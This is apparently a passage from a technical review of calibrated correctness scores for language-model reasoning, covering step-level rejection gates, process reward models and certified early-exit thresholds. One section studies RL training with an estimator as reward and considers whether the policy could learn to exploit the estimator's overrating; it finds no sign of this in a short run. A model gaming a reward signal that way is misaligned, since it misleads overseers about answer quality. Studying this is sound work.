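Another of Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments shows both events in the same traces. They took 800 failed answers to hard MATH problems and had FxAI-DM mark the first error in each. Qwen3-1.7B, which had written the answers, then tried again four times from just before the marked step and four times from just after it. It succeeded in 13.3% of the attempts from before the step and 6.9% of those from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The marked steps therefore lower the chance of success, which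 supports the judgement that they are errors. But the chance of success was only 13.3% even before the marked steps, where FxAI-DM had found nothing wrong.

ProcessBench also contains 521 solutions with a correct final answer but an error in an earlier step. On average over the four subsets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B finds the exact faulty step in 53.9% of them, and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM in 13.9%. A likely reason is that their training labels differ. *Math-Shepherd* labels steps using rollouts alone, whereas the Qwen team kept a solution only if a language model acting as judge placed the first error at the same step as the rollouts did. In a trial with 860,000 samples, about 40% passed this filter.

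Step validity doesn't depend on which model continues the trace, but either event is still hard to estimate on unfamiliar problems. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, a PRM's errors centred on zero for new problems from a dataset it had trained on. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training, although the rollouts came from the same source. Agnihotri and Kapoor's step results don't test this kind of change, because their fitting and test data both come from ProcessBench.

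### Where calibration fails on whole answers

They did test it for whole answers, using the question of whether the final answer is correct. The Platt fit for this question used answers to MATH problems, 36% of which were correct. On the problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, where the mean score was 0.28 and the accuracy was 0.17, FxAI-DM had an ECE of 0.11.

The scores still ranked these answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. But a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, only about 58% of the accepted answers would have been right.

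As with the probes on AIME, the scores were too high because a smaller share of answers was correct than in the fitting data (17% compared with 36%). On the full set of training problems, where most answers were correct, the scores were indeed slightly too low. FxAI-DM can identify some hard problems, but evidently not well enough to adjust its scores fully.

The five subjects in PPE show how far one fit carries. The last column gives the accuracy of answers with a raw score above 0.9, before any Platt fit:

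| Subject | Answers correct | ECE, raw | ECE, fitted on MATH | Accuracy above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

FxAI-DM's MATH fit lowered its ECE in all four other subjects, while the softmax judge's MATH fit raised its ECE in all four. This is partly because FxAI-DM's fit is almost purely a downward shift, which helps wherever scores are too high. The softmax judge's fit also compresses the scores, and the right amount of compression may differ by subject.

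The failure is clearest on code, where 487 answers scored above 0.9, so the 74% accuracy figure is reliable to within about four percentage points. The GPQA figure is based on only 49 answers and could be off by 12 points. The calibration fitted on MATH lowers a raw score of 0.9 only to 0.85, which is still too high for code.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the failure on code to missing knowledge: a model that reads a program without running it can't see an edge case that fails a hidden test. This explains why the model can't always tell good programs from bad ones, but not why it is overconfident. A calibrated estimator missing the same knowledge would give such programs lower scores. Labels from the subject being scored can correct this overconfidence. Refitting on 100 code answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, with an improvement in 19 of 20 splits.

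A hundred labels can correct only fairly large errors. If half the answers are right, the accuracy in a sample of 100 has a standard error of five percentage points, and a refit on that sample is subject to the same uncertainty. Such a refit can still remove much of the error on code, but on GPQA it reduced the error only from the MATH fit's 0.088 to 0.075. The average validity of steps can be estimated more precisely, because 100 solutions supply hundreds of step labels and 87% of those steps are valid.

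More labels might not improve the two-number fit. Agnihotri and Kapoor retrained FxAI-DM's whole output layer on 1,600 PPE answers, and the Brier score fell only from 0.179 to 0.178. A new output layer for the original Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.198, so most of FxAI-DM's advantage seems to come from its hidden states.

### A fixed estimator and a changing model

An estimator can also lose its calibration when developers update the model it evaluates. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this while training Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The estimator's score was the reward, so training could favor answers that scored well without being right. The Platt fit used answers from four other models and stayed fixed throughout training.

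Each training run produced 25,600 answers, which the researchers checked against the reference answers:

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Softmax judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

With this many answers, chance explains little of either ECE. Both estimators' scores were too low on average, which accounts for most of their calibration error. A small set of fresh labels could therefore remove much of that error. FxAI-DM's gap stayed about the same for all 100 training steps, so there is no sign that the model learned to exploit it.

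The two rows describe different answers, because each estimator judged answers from the model it was used to train. Both runs started from the same model and used the same problems, so the comparison is still informative. But 100 steps is a short run, and it covered only mathematics. A longer run would give the model more time to drift toward answers the estimator overrates.

Training with FxAI-DM's scores raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as training with the reference answers (76.9%). Training with random rewards raised it only to 72.8%. Training with the softmax judge's scores raised it to 75.5%, even though the judge's calibration error is almost twice FxAI-DM's. With one run for each reward, the 1.3-point difference between the two estimators is within the noise.

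## Accepting or rejecting one step at a time

A step gate either keeps a newly written step or replaces it with another sampled from the same point, so it can help only if it gives those candidates different scores.

Suppose 80% of the steps a model might write next lead to a correct answer with probability 0.95, and the other 20% with probability 0.20. An estimator that assigns every step the average, 0.80, is perfectly calibrated, but a gate that uses it must accept all of these steps or reject all of them. Rejecting doesn't help, because the replacement step has the same average chance of success. A gate that detected the bad steps and replaced them with good ones would raise the success probability to 0.95.

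### High AUROC without any choice between steps

Such an estimator can also have a high AUROC, as the earlier example with questions A and B showed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the measure into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{overall}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both cases come from the same problem. If $n$ problems contribute equally many cases, $\lambda$ is at most $1/n$. With 100 such problems, raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add at most 0.005 to the overall AUROC.

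A correctness estimator can have a high AUROC across problems even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 problems, and scored each solution by how often the other solutions to its problem were correct. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, although it ignores the text of both problem and solution. In a second test, a probe read a 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. A probe that reads later steps may well do better, but a step gate also has a harder task, since its candidates share the preceding text as well as the problem.

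A single fixed threshold would be awkward to use even with exact success probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly every step on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and hardly any on a problem it solves 95% of the time. The gate needs to test whether a step is worse than is typical for its problem.

### The rollout cost of a step label

Xiong and colleagues designed Self-Step Rejection for this comparison. They trained a separate gate for each of three reasoning models: Qwen3-14B, R1-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The most direct training label, the change in success probability from just before a step to just after it, would be noisy because both values have to be estimated from rollouts and their difference contains the noise of both.

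To detect a difference $\delta$ between two success probabilities near $\mu$ with 80% power, each of them needs about this many rollouts:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

For a change of 0.05 around $\mu = 0.5$, this gives about 1,600 at each end of the step. That was the typical change in the Qwen3-14B trace whose success probability fell from 0.891 to 0.188. With 16 rollouts at each end, only changes of about 0.5 would be reliably detectable. Labelling 1,000 traces of nine steps each to the higher standard would take more than 14 million rollouts. (Park and colleagues used eight per partial trace for their budget gate, which needs the level of the success probability and not its change.)

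An audit on five sets of contest problems gave these results:

| Model | Mean absolute change per step | Changes resolved with 16 rollouts | Spread among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.215 | 24.0% | 0.113 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.051 | 2.3% | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.140 | 18.7% | 0.184 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the success probability among steps sampled from the same point, after subtracting rollout noise. Xiong and colleagues don't say they corrected the first column this way, so it may overstate the real changes. Even when the true success probability is 0.5 both times, two estimates from 16 rollouts each differ by 0.14 on average. The audit was also small, and the 95% interval for GPT-OSS-20B's share of resolved changes is 2.9% to 47.2%.

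The candidates do differ, however, and most are good. Among 27 steps sampled from one point, the median success probability was 0.938, and only two steps were at 0.5 or below. A gate can therefore accept most steps immediately and use extra tokens only to replace the few bad ones.

### Labelling the first clear drop

Small losses add up along a trace, so the total is much easier to detect than any single change. By the formula, detecting the fall from 0.891 to 0.188 takes only about eight rollouts at each end. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare every step with the start of the trace. They set a barrier 30% below the starting success probability, label the first step that is clearly below it "reject", and label earlier steps that are clearly above it "accept".

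In this invented example, 13 of 16 rollouts from the bare question succeed, so the barrier is at 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57:

| Trace up to | Correct rollouts out of 16 | Distance from barrier | Standard error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 14 | +0.31 | 0.11 | Accept |
| Step 2 | 10 | +0.06 | 0.14 | None |
| Step 3 | 5 | −0.26 | 0.13 | Reject |
| Step 4 | 4 | | | None |

Step 4 gets no label because its low success probability may result from step 3. The actual procedure starts with eight rollouts and increases to 12 and then 16 only if the result is still unclear. The barrier is relative because a starting probability of 0.2 could never fall by a fixed 0.3. The procedure excludes problems on which every initial rollout fails.

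"Clearly" means by more than one standard error. This is a lenient standard, because a step exactly on the barrier would get a label about a third of the time at each check. The method can also attribute a gradual decline to the wrong step. If the success probability starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.10 at each step, the first step gets "accept", the next two get no label and the fourth gets "reject", although all four lowered the probability equally. The "reject" label means that the trace has by then lost much of its chance of success, and the fourth step may be only partly responsible.

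### Training on pairs and on final answers

The gate could still learn to recognise hard problems or late positions in a trace. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues sample several candidates from the same point near the drop and pair accepted candidates with rejected ones. If $z_a$ and $z_r$ are the log-odds of the two scores, the pairwise loss is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(z_a - z_r)}\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two steps score the same, 0.13 if the accepted step scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. An estimator that uses only the problem gives both steps the same score, so its loss is always 0.69. Training adds this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to an ordinary yes-or-no loss on single steps.

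A second stage trains the gate on final answers. The system makes eight complete attempts at a problem, accepting each step at random with a probability that depends on the score. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus the average reward for the group. If six of the eight attempts are correct, training makes the decisions in those six more likely, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the decisions in the other two less likely, with a weight of 0.75 each. A group has no effect on training if its attempts are all correct or all wrong.

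This training gives little reason to expect calibrated scores. The pairwise loss doesn't change if both scores rise by the same amount, and the final-answer stage rewards useful decisions regardless of the scores behind them. The single-step loss also weights "accept" and "reject" labels differently, which shifts the odds as the weighted loss did for the early-exit probes.

### Results and ablations

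In use, the model writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens. If the gate rejects it, the model tries again, up to eight times at one position and with at most 12 rejections per problem. If all eight attempts fail, the system keeps the one with the highest score. The test set has 293 problems from five contest benchmarks, and the accuracies below weight the five equally:

| Model | Single pass | Random rejection | LATTS | Self-Step Rejection | Tokens, Self-Step Rejection |
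|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| R1-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 1.40× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.7% | 60.3% | 56.3% | 66.8% | 1.28× |

Self-Step Rejection raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points and used 1.21 to 1.40 times the tokens of a single pass. The best methods that sample whole solutions were 0.5 to 3.8 points more accurate than Self-Step Rejection, but they used more than seven times the tokens of a single pass. For Qwen3-14B, the gate lengthened a full evaluation only from 1.09 to 1.26 hours. Training took about 200 hours per model on one server with H200 chips.

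The baselines are less certain than the table suggests. Every single-pass accuracy corresponds to a whole number of problems, which would rarely happen if the accuracies were averaged over three runs, so that baseline probably comes from one run. The standard error of one run is about three points, which makes the gains of ten points convincing and the gain of 5.4 points less so. But accuracy rose on all five benchmarks for all three models. On the two benchmarks with 100 problems each, all the results for LATTS (another step gate) and random rejection are multiples of one thirtieth, so these two methods were probably tested on only 30 problems from each.

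For Qwen3-14B, Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the training:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| "Reject" label for every step below the barrier | 57.1% | 1.62× |
| No pairwise loss | 58.5% | 1.14× |
| No training on final answers | 60.0% | 1.12× |

Labelling every low step as "reject" lowers accuracy the most, because it trains the gate to keep rejecting steps after a trace has gone wrong, when a replacement can't repair the earlier error. The last two versions also used fewer tokens than the full method, so part of their drop in accuracy comes from resampling less. When the full method rejected fewer steps and used 1.14 times the tokens, its accuracy was 62.1%. At equal token use, the pairwise loss therefore adds about 3.6 points instead of 6.1, and the final-answer stage adds between one and two points instead of 4.6.

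The paper also compares the gate with several other estimators, including an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a probe on hidden states and a simple estimator that uses only a step's length and position. For each, it plots overall AUROC next to AUROC among candidate steps from the same point. Some estimators discriminate well overall but much less well among candidates from the same point. The gate does better on this second measure, the one that matters for rejection.

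How much can replacing one step gain? If a gate rejects a share $r$ of candidates whose success probabilities have standard deviation $s$, replacing the rejected ones raises the average by at most

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}$$

With $s = 0.113$ and a rejection rate of 17.8%, the limit is 0.053, so a ten-point gain for Qwen3-14B must build up over several of the roughly nine steps in a trace. In an offline test, accepted steps had a success probability 0.121 above the average candidate's, compared with 0.094 before the final-answer stage. Both values exceed the limit, so the test must have used a higher rejection rate or candidates that differed more than those in the audit.

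### A threshold set by rejection rate

Xiong and colleagues chose their threshold to match a target rejection rate. They don't treat the score as a probability, so they don't use a threshold such as 0.8 derived from the consequences of wrong decisions. An oracle gate had rejected 17.8% of candidates, so they set the threshold at the score below which 17.8% of candidates fell on held-out problems. They set it before the final-answer stage and kept it fixed afterwards. On the test problems, Qwen3-14B's gate rejected 21.0% of candidates.

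There is a good case for this choice. The threshold requires only scores, with no labels, and as with any tuned threshold only their ranking matters. It also makes the cost predictable. At a rejection rate $r$, each accepted step takes $1/(1-r)$ samples on average, or 1.22 at 17.8%. The exact rate hardly matters above a certain point, since replacing a good step with another good one wastes tokens but does no other harm:

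| Target rejection rate | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60.3% | 1.07× |
| 12.5% | 62.1% | 1.14× |
| 17.8% | 64.6% | 1.21× |
| 22.0% | 64.6% | 1.27× |
| 30.0% | 64.7% | 1.37× |

But a rejection rate doesn't indicate how many steps are bad. If 5% are bad, a gate that rejects 17.8% discards at least 12.8% of all candidates unnecessarily. If 40% are bad, 27% of the accepted steps are bad even with a perfect ranking. An operator can't tell from the scores which case applies, or how likely an accepted step is to lead to a correct answer. When tokens become cheaper, calibrated success probabilities would show which further steps are worth replacing. Without them, the operator has to run the whole system at several rejection rates on problems with known answers, as in the table.

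The threshold may also need adjusting for new kinds of problems. In *Look Before You Leap*, Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues (2026) gate much shorter pieces of text, drafts of ten tokens. Their gate computes scores from how the hidden states change between layers, and accepts the longest opening part of the draft that scores high enough. They choose the threshold to meet a target acceptance rate, using the scores on 20 to 50 unlabelled prompts. On MATH500, the observed rate was slightly below the target for targets from 5% to 30%, although their main experiments use 80%. The method assumes that new prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and they advise setting it again for very different subjects.

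### Using the score as an acceptance probability

*LATTS* (Locally Adaptive Test-Time Scaling; Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate verifier, mostly the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, to score each step written by a Llama model with 1 or 3 billion parameters. One version accepts a step if its score reaches a threshold, and the other accepts it with a probability equal to its score. If the average score at some point in the trace is 0.25, the second version needs four attempts on average, so it spends more tokens on difficult steps.

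After 32 failed attempts, the system can give up, keep the best candidate, go back one step or start again. Going back one step gave the best trade-off between accuracy and token use in a test with a strict threshold.

On MATH500, the 1-billion-parameter model with LATTS matched beam search's best result using about a fiftieth of the tokens. These counts exclude the verifier, which is seven times as large as the model it checks. At a threshold of 0.99, LATTS called the verifier about 20 times per problem, compared with 80 for a version of beam search that generated a similar number of tokens. A single solution was most accurate with the strictest threshold, 0.99, but voting over many solutions worked better with random acceptance, which leaves more variety. On the harder AIME problems, the strictest threshold was best regardless of the number of solutions.

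When a gate accepts each step with probability equal to its score, the score's numerical value matters as well as its ranking. Suppose two kinds of step are equally common, and their true probabilities of being right are 0.9 and 0.3. With calibrated scores, 75% of the accepted steps are of the better kind. With scores of 0.99 and 0.80, which rank the steps identically, only 55% are. A gate with a threshold tuned to each set of scores would accept the same steps in both cases.

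Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, show what calibration buys here. If every trace could be accepted with exactly its probability of being correct, the accepted traces would be a fair sample of the model's correct ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{trace})\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trace})}{P(\text{correct})} = P(\text{trace} \mid \text{correct})$$

Their own system multiplies two scores, one for the validity of the step and one for eventual success, and raises the product to a power $\alpha$ to get an acceptance probability. The formula corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, but raising $\alpha$ to 10 increased average accuracy on five benchmarks from 59.5% to 63.1%. This setting is much stricter, turning a product of 0.9 into an acceptance probability of only 0.35. It also used 50% more tokens, which may explain part of the gain. The system ends with a majority vote,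 which benefits from accurate traces even if they aren't a fair sample. It also allows only five candidates per step. At $\alpha = 1$, it rejected all five in 46% of cases and had to pick one anyway.

Both scores contributed. At $\alpha = 10$, using only step validity gave 61.8%, and using only eventual success gave 62.4%.

LATTS did much worse in Xiong and colleagues' comparison than in its own paper. Xiong and colleagues used larger models that wrote long reasoning traces, and a verifier that can guide a model with 1 billion parameters may be of little help to one with 14 billion. The two papers probably also used different test problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

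### Sending uncertain checks to a larger model

*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) uses a gate to speed up a large model. A small model drafts five steps, and the large model writes its own versions of all five in parallel. The small model then judges whether the two versions of each step mean the same, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict, "Yes" or "No". If its confidence is at least 0.9, the verdict stands. Otherwise the large model makes the comparison. The system keeps the drafted steps up to the first mismatch. The method saves waiting time because the large model writes several steps at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps the large model writes.

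The confidence concerns agreement between two steps, and both could be wrong. Liu and He took the large model's verdicts as the reference and tested two pairs of models on MATH500:

| Small and large model | All verdicts correct | Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 correct | Share with that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B and 32B | 56% | 81% | 61% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | 71% | 87% | 85% |

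They describe the small models as well calibrated within their range of competence, but they don't report ECE, and their figures indicate overconfidence. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more have a mean confidence of at least 0.9, which exceeds their accuracy by at least nine percentage points for the first pair and three for the second. The Qwen3 figures are also inconsistent, because if 85% of verdicts have this confidence and 87% of those are correct, then at least 74% of all verdicts are correct, but the reported figure is 71%.

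The gate still works well. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, it made the DeepSeek pair 1.68 times as fast as the large model alone, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.5%. The Qwen3 pair was 1.30 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.2%. Many wrong decisions are harmless, since rejecting a good draft only wastes time and a step can differ from the large model's version without being wrong.

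For the DeepSeek pair, Liu and He also varied the threshold:

| Who compares the steps | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.9% | 2.17× |
| Both, threshold 0.80 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Both, threshold 0.90 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Both, threshold 0.95 | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Large model only | 81.8% | 1.42× |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 reduces accuracy by nine points and increases speed only slightly. If another small model were slightly more confident in the same verdicts, a threshold of 0.90 could have the same effect as 0.80 does here. Fixing the share of comparisons sent to the large model would correct for such a shift, but it would send too few when the small model is wrong more often. Liu and He warn that the confidence may be less informative for other models and tasks.

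## Certifying a stopping threshold on held-out questions

An early-exit gate can have a reliable limit on its error rate even if its scores are poor. The operator runs the gate with a given threshold on held-out questions with known answers, counts the errors that stopping causes, and uses the threshold only if the count is low enough to rule out a high error rate. If the scores are poor, only very cautious thresholds pass, so the model uses more tokens, but the limit on errors still holds. Researchers call the held-out questions a calibration set, although the procedure doesn't change the scores.

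### Testing one threshold

A common procedure of this kind is Learn-then-Test, developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. Dong and colleagues apply it to early exit, counting a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but the gate returns a wrong answer. The operator chooses a risk target $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of lost questions, and an error level $\delta$, the acceptable chance of approving an unsafe threshold. In the examples here, both are 5%.

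The null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true risk exceeds $\alpha$. If the gate loses $k$ of $n$ held-out questions, the p-value is

$$\Pr[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k] = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The p-value is the probability of losing at most the observed number of questions if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$. A higher risk would make such a low count even less likely. The threshold passes if the p-value is at most $\delta$.

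With 250 questions, a gate with a risk of 5% loses 12.5 on average. The p-value is 0.031 for six lost questions and 0.065 for seven, so at most six may be lost. With 99 questions it is 0.039 for one and 0.122 for two, so only one may be lost. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Held-out questions | Most that may be lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | No threshold can pass | |
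| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 660 | 23 | 3.5% |

Small samples therefore make the gate much more cautious than the target requires. With 250 questions, a threshold with a true risk of 2% passes 76% of the time, and one with a true risk of 3% only 38% of the time, although both meet the target. The risks Dong and colleagues measured on separate test questions follow the same pattern. At a 5% target, their certified gates lost 1.0–1.8% of the questions on GPQA-Diamond, where they had 99 held-out questions, and 2.2–2.9% on MATH-500, where they had 250.

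### From cautious to bold thresholds

An operator will want to test many thresholds and use the cheapest one that passes. But if there are 100 unsafe thresholds and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be far above 5%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by going through the thresholds from the most cautious to the boldest and stopping at the first failure. In this invented example, the operator would use a threshold of 0.90:

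| Threshold | Lost out of 250 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.00004 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.031 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 8 | 0.119 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 6 | | Not tested |

The procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each test can therefore use the full 5%. The operator has to fix the thresholds and their order before looking at the labels. After testing stops, the operator may not choose a later threshold, such as 0.80, because it happened to lose few questions.

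The choice of test matters a great deal at these sample sizes. Dividing the 5% equally among 101 thresholds would allow only two lost questions out of 250. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how rare the losses are, replaces the binomial p-value with

$$e^{-2n(\alpha-k/n)^2}$$

With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% target, no threshold can be certified on fewer than 600 questions, even if there are no losses. The learned gate of Dong and colleagues saved an average of 22.7% of tokens when thresholds were tested in a fixed sequence with the binomial test. The savings fell to 13.8% when the error level was divided among the thresholds, and to 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

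Conformal risk control, a related method, gives a weaker guarantee but lets the gate stop earlier. It requires $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$, which allows 11 lost questions out of 250. The risk is then at most 5% on average over the held-out sets the operator might have drawn. It can be higher for a particular set, and the method doesn't limit how often this happens. The method also assumes that stopping earlier never reduces the number of lost questions.

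Both guarantees assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

### Which error does the guarantee cover?

A certificate's usefulness depends on how error is defined, and the definitions differed widely among the first gates of this kind. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied Learn-then-Test to linear probes on hidden states. The last-layer vectors were averaged over each step before the probes were fitted, and the probe scores were smoothed over ten steps. One probe estimated whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now. A second estimated whether the current answer matched the one the model would give at the end of its full budget. A third estimated whether a step attempted an answer without adding anything new.

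Some questions are too hard for the model at any length, so with the correctness probe, the error rate may exceed the target at every threshold, even one that never stops a trace early. This probe was overconfident in the experiments. Measuring agreement with the final answer instead of correctness avoids the problem, because a trace that runs to the end always agrees with its own final answer. This measure also requires no reference answers.

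However, the bounded quantity is the probe's own error. If $y$ is 1 when the current answer matches the final one and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the probe's score, the risk is the average of

$$|y-f|$$

A perfectly calibrated probe that outputs 0.9 has an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although stopping would change only 10% of the answers. The bound does limit changed answers indirectly. If the gate stops only at scores of at least $\lambda$, every changed answer contributes at least $\lambda$ to the risk, so the share of changed answers is at most the risk divided by $\lambda$. A risk of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.8 give a limit of 12.5%. (The binomial test is exact only for losses of 0 or 1, and this loss also takes values in between, so the stated confidence is approximate.)

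Wu and colleagues trained on 500 difficult questions, set the thresholds on 450 and tested on the remaining 50. Three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. Fifty questions are too few to check a risk of a few percent, since each question accounts for two percentage points. On other benchmarks the savings were at most 20%, and the gate beat a fixed token limit on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond but only matched it on MATH-500.

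In *LYNX*, the probe scores the chance that stopping now gives a correct answer. The gate checks this score only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". According to the paper, a confidence setting of 95% ensures that at least 95% of the answers returned early are correct, but the published formula sets the threshold so that 95% of the *correct* answers in the held-out data would pass. This limits how many safe exits the gate misses, but not how many wrong answers it returns. Under this formula, a higher confidence setting would also make the gate stop more often, but in the experiments it stopped less often.

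The worked examples in *LYNX* use a different rule, under which the gate stops only if the score is implausibly high for a wrong answer. If the threshold were set from the wrong answers in the held-out data, this rule would limit the share of wrong answers that pass, which differs from the share of exits that are wrong. Suppose a hard problem set produces 100 correct and 900 wrong intermediate answers. If 5% of the wrong answers pass, the gate accepts 45 of them. Even if all 100 correct answers also pass, 31% of the accepted answers are wrong.

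One published result is hard to reconcile with the stated guarantee. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters saved 74% of its tokens at a confidence setting of 70%, with an overall accuracy of 40.6%. If 70% of the early answers had been right, at most 58% of the traces could have stopped early, and those traces would have had to contain at least 74% of all tokens, which is possible but unlikely. The researchers had set the threshold on competition mathematics, and they warn that it may be inaccurate on other tasks. On mathematics, a stronger model, QwQ-32B, saved less. At a 95% setting, it used 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.8%. On AIME 2024, it used 19% fewer tokens and answered two fewer of the 30 questions correctly.

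*Conformal Thinking*, by Wang and colleagues, limits wrong exits directly. It defines the risk of the upper threshold as the share of all questions on which the gate stops there with a wrong answer. If the gate stops on 20 of 100 questions and gets five of them wrong, the risk is 5%, even though a quarter of the early answers are wrong. A trace that never reaches the threshold can't add to the risk, so a sufficiently cautious gate always meets the limit.

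The loss for the lower threshold, at which the system gives up, depends on how often the model's answer would have been correct if it had continued. If ten checks remain, including the current one, and the answer would have been correct at four of them, the loss is 0.4. Wang and colleagues compare an upper confidence bound on each risk with its target instead of testing the thresholds in sequence. Their candidates use scores such as the probability of the current answer, the entropy of the model's predictions after its reasoning is forced to end, a probe, and the token count. The system keeps the most efficient candidate that passes.

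The test of the procedure used Qwen3-8B on past AIME problems, with 40 random splits of only 50 held-out problems each. Thresholds chosen by measured risk alone often exceeded the target risk on the other problems. With the allowance for sampling error, the risk stayed below the target. Savings are reported as curves, with no single summary figure. No score was the most efficient at every risk level, and the lower threshold helped mainly when at least half of the problems were too hard for the model. The two thresholds were chosen one after the other, which is simpler than certifying them together but makes the combined guarantee less rigorous.

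### Counting only what stopping loses

If wrong exits count as errors, a gate is penalised for stopping on a question that the model would have got wrong anyway. The risk that Dong and colleagues limit leaves these questions out. Let $F$ be 1 if the answer after full reasoning is correct, and $C$ be 1 if the answer that the gate returns is correct. The lost-correct risk is

$$R = \Pr(F=1,\; C=0)$$

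On the problem about Allen's age, a gate that stopped at 256 tokens would return 112 and lose the question. The risk also limits the drop in accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{gate}} = R - \Pr(F=0,\; C=1) \le R$$

The subtracted term covers questions on which the model would have abandoned a correct answer if it had continued.

LearnStop, the gate from Dong and colleagues, requests an intermediate answer at up to 14 points in the trace. At each point, a logistic regression combines eight features, including the probability of the answer, whether it repeats the previous one, the tokens used so far, and how often the model has written words like "wait". The regression is trained to predict whether stopping is safe, rather than whether the current answer is correct. A point is labeled safe if the current answer is correct or if full reasoning also ends in a wrong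 answer.

This label brings the gate closer to the stopping rule $p \ge v - c$. The gain from finishing is

$$v - p = \Pr(F=1,C=0) - \Pr(F=0,C=1)$$

so it can't exceed the probability of losing the question. If that probability is below $c$, stopping is at least as good as finishing. A correctness label tells the gate only about $p$ and makes it continue on hopeless questions, where $p$ and $v$ are both low.

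The difference is large in practice. The experiments cover 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the Qwen3 models' token savings were 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points lower with the correctness label. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gate with the correctness label saved 11.3 to 22.6 points less than a static budget, whereas LearnStop saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less. Between 62% and 81% of the shortfall with the correctness label came from questions that full reasoning answers wrongly. But the correctness label was better in three of the 15 combinations, most clearly for R1-Llama-8B on MATH-500, where it saved 22.3% compared with 14.9%.

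### Is a learned gate better than a static budget?

Any gate looks good compared with letting every trace run to the end, so Dong and colleagues also certify a static budget, where the model gives an answer only once, at the cutoff. They test budgets from long to short, with the same risk target and held-out questions as for LearnStop.

These are the shares of generated tokens saved at a 5% risk target, averaged over 50 random divisions of the questions into held-out and test halves:

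| Task and model | Static budget | LearnStop | Same gate, correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
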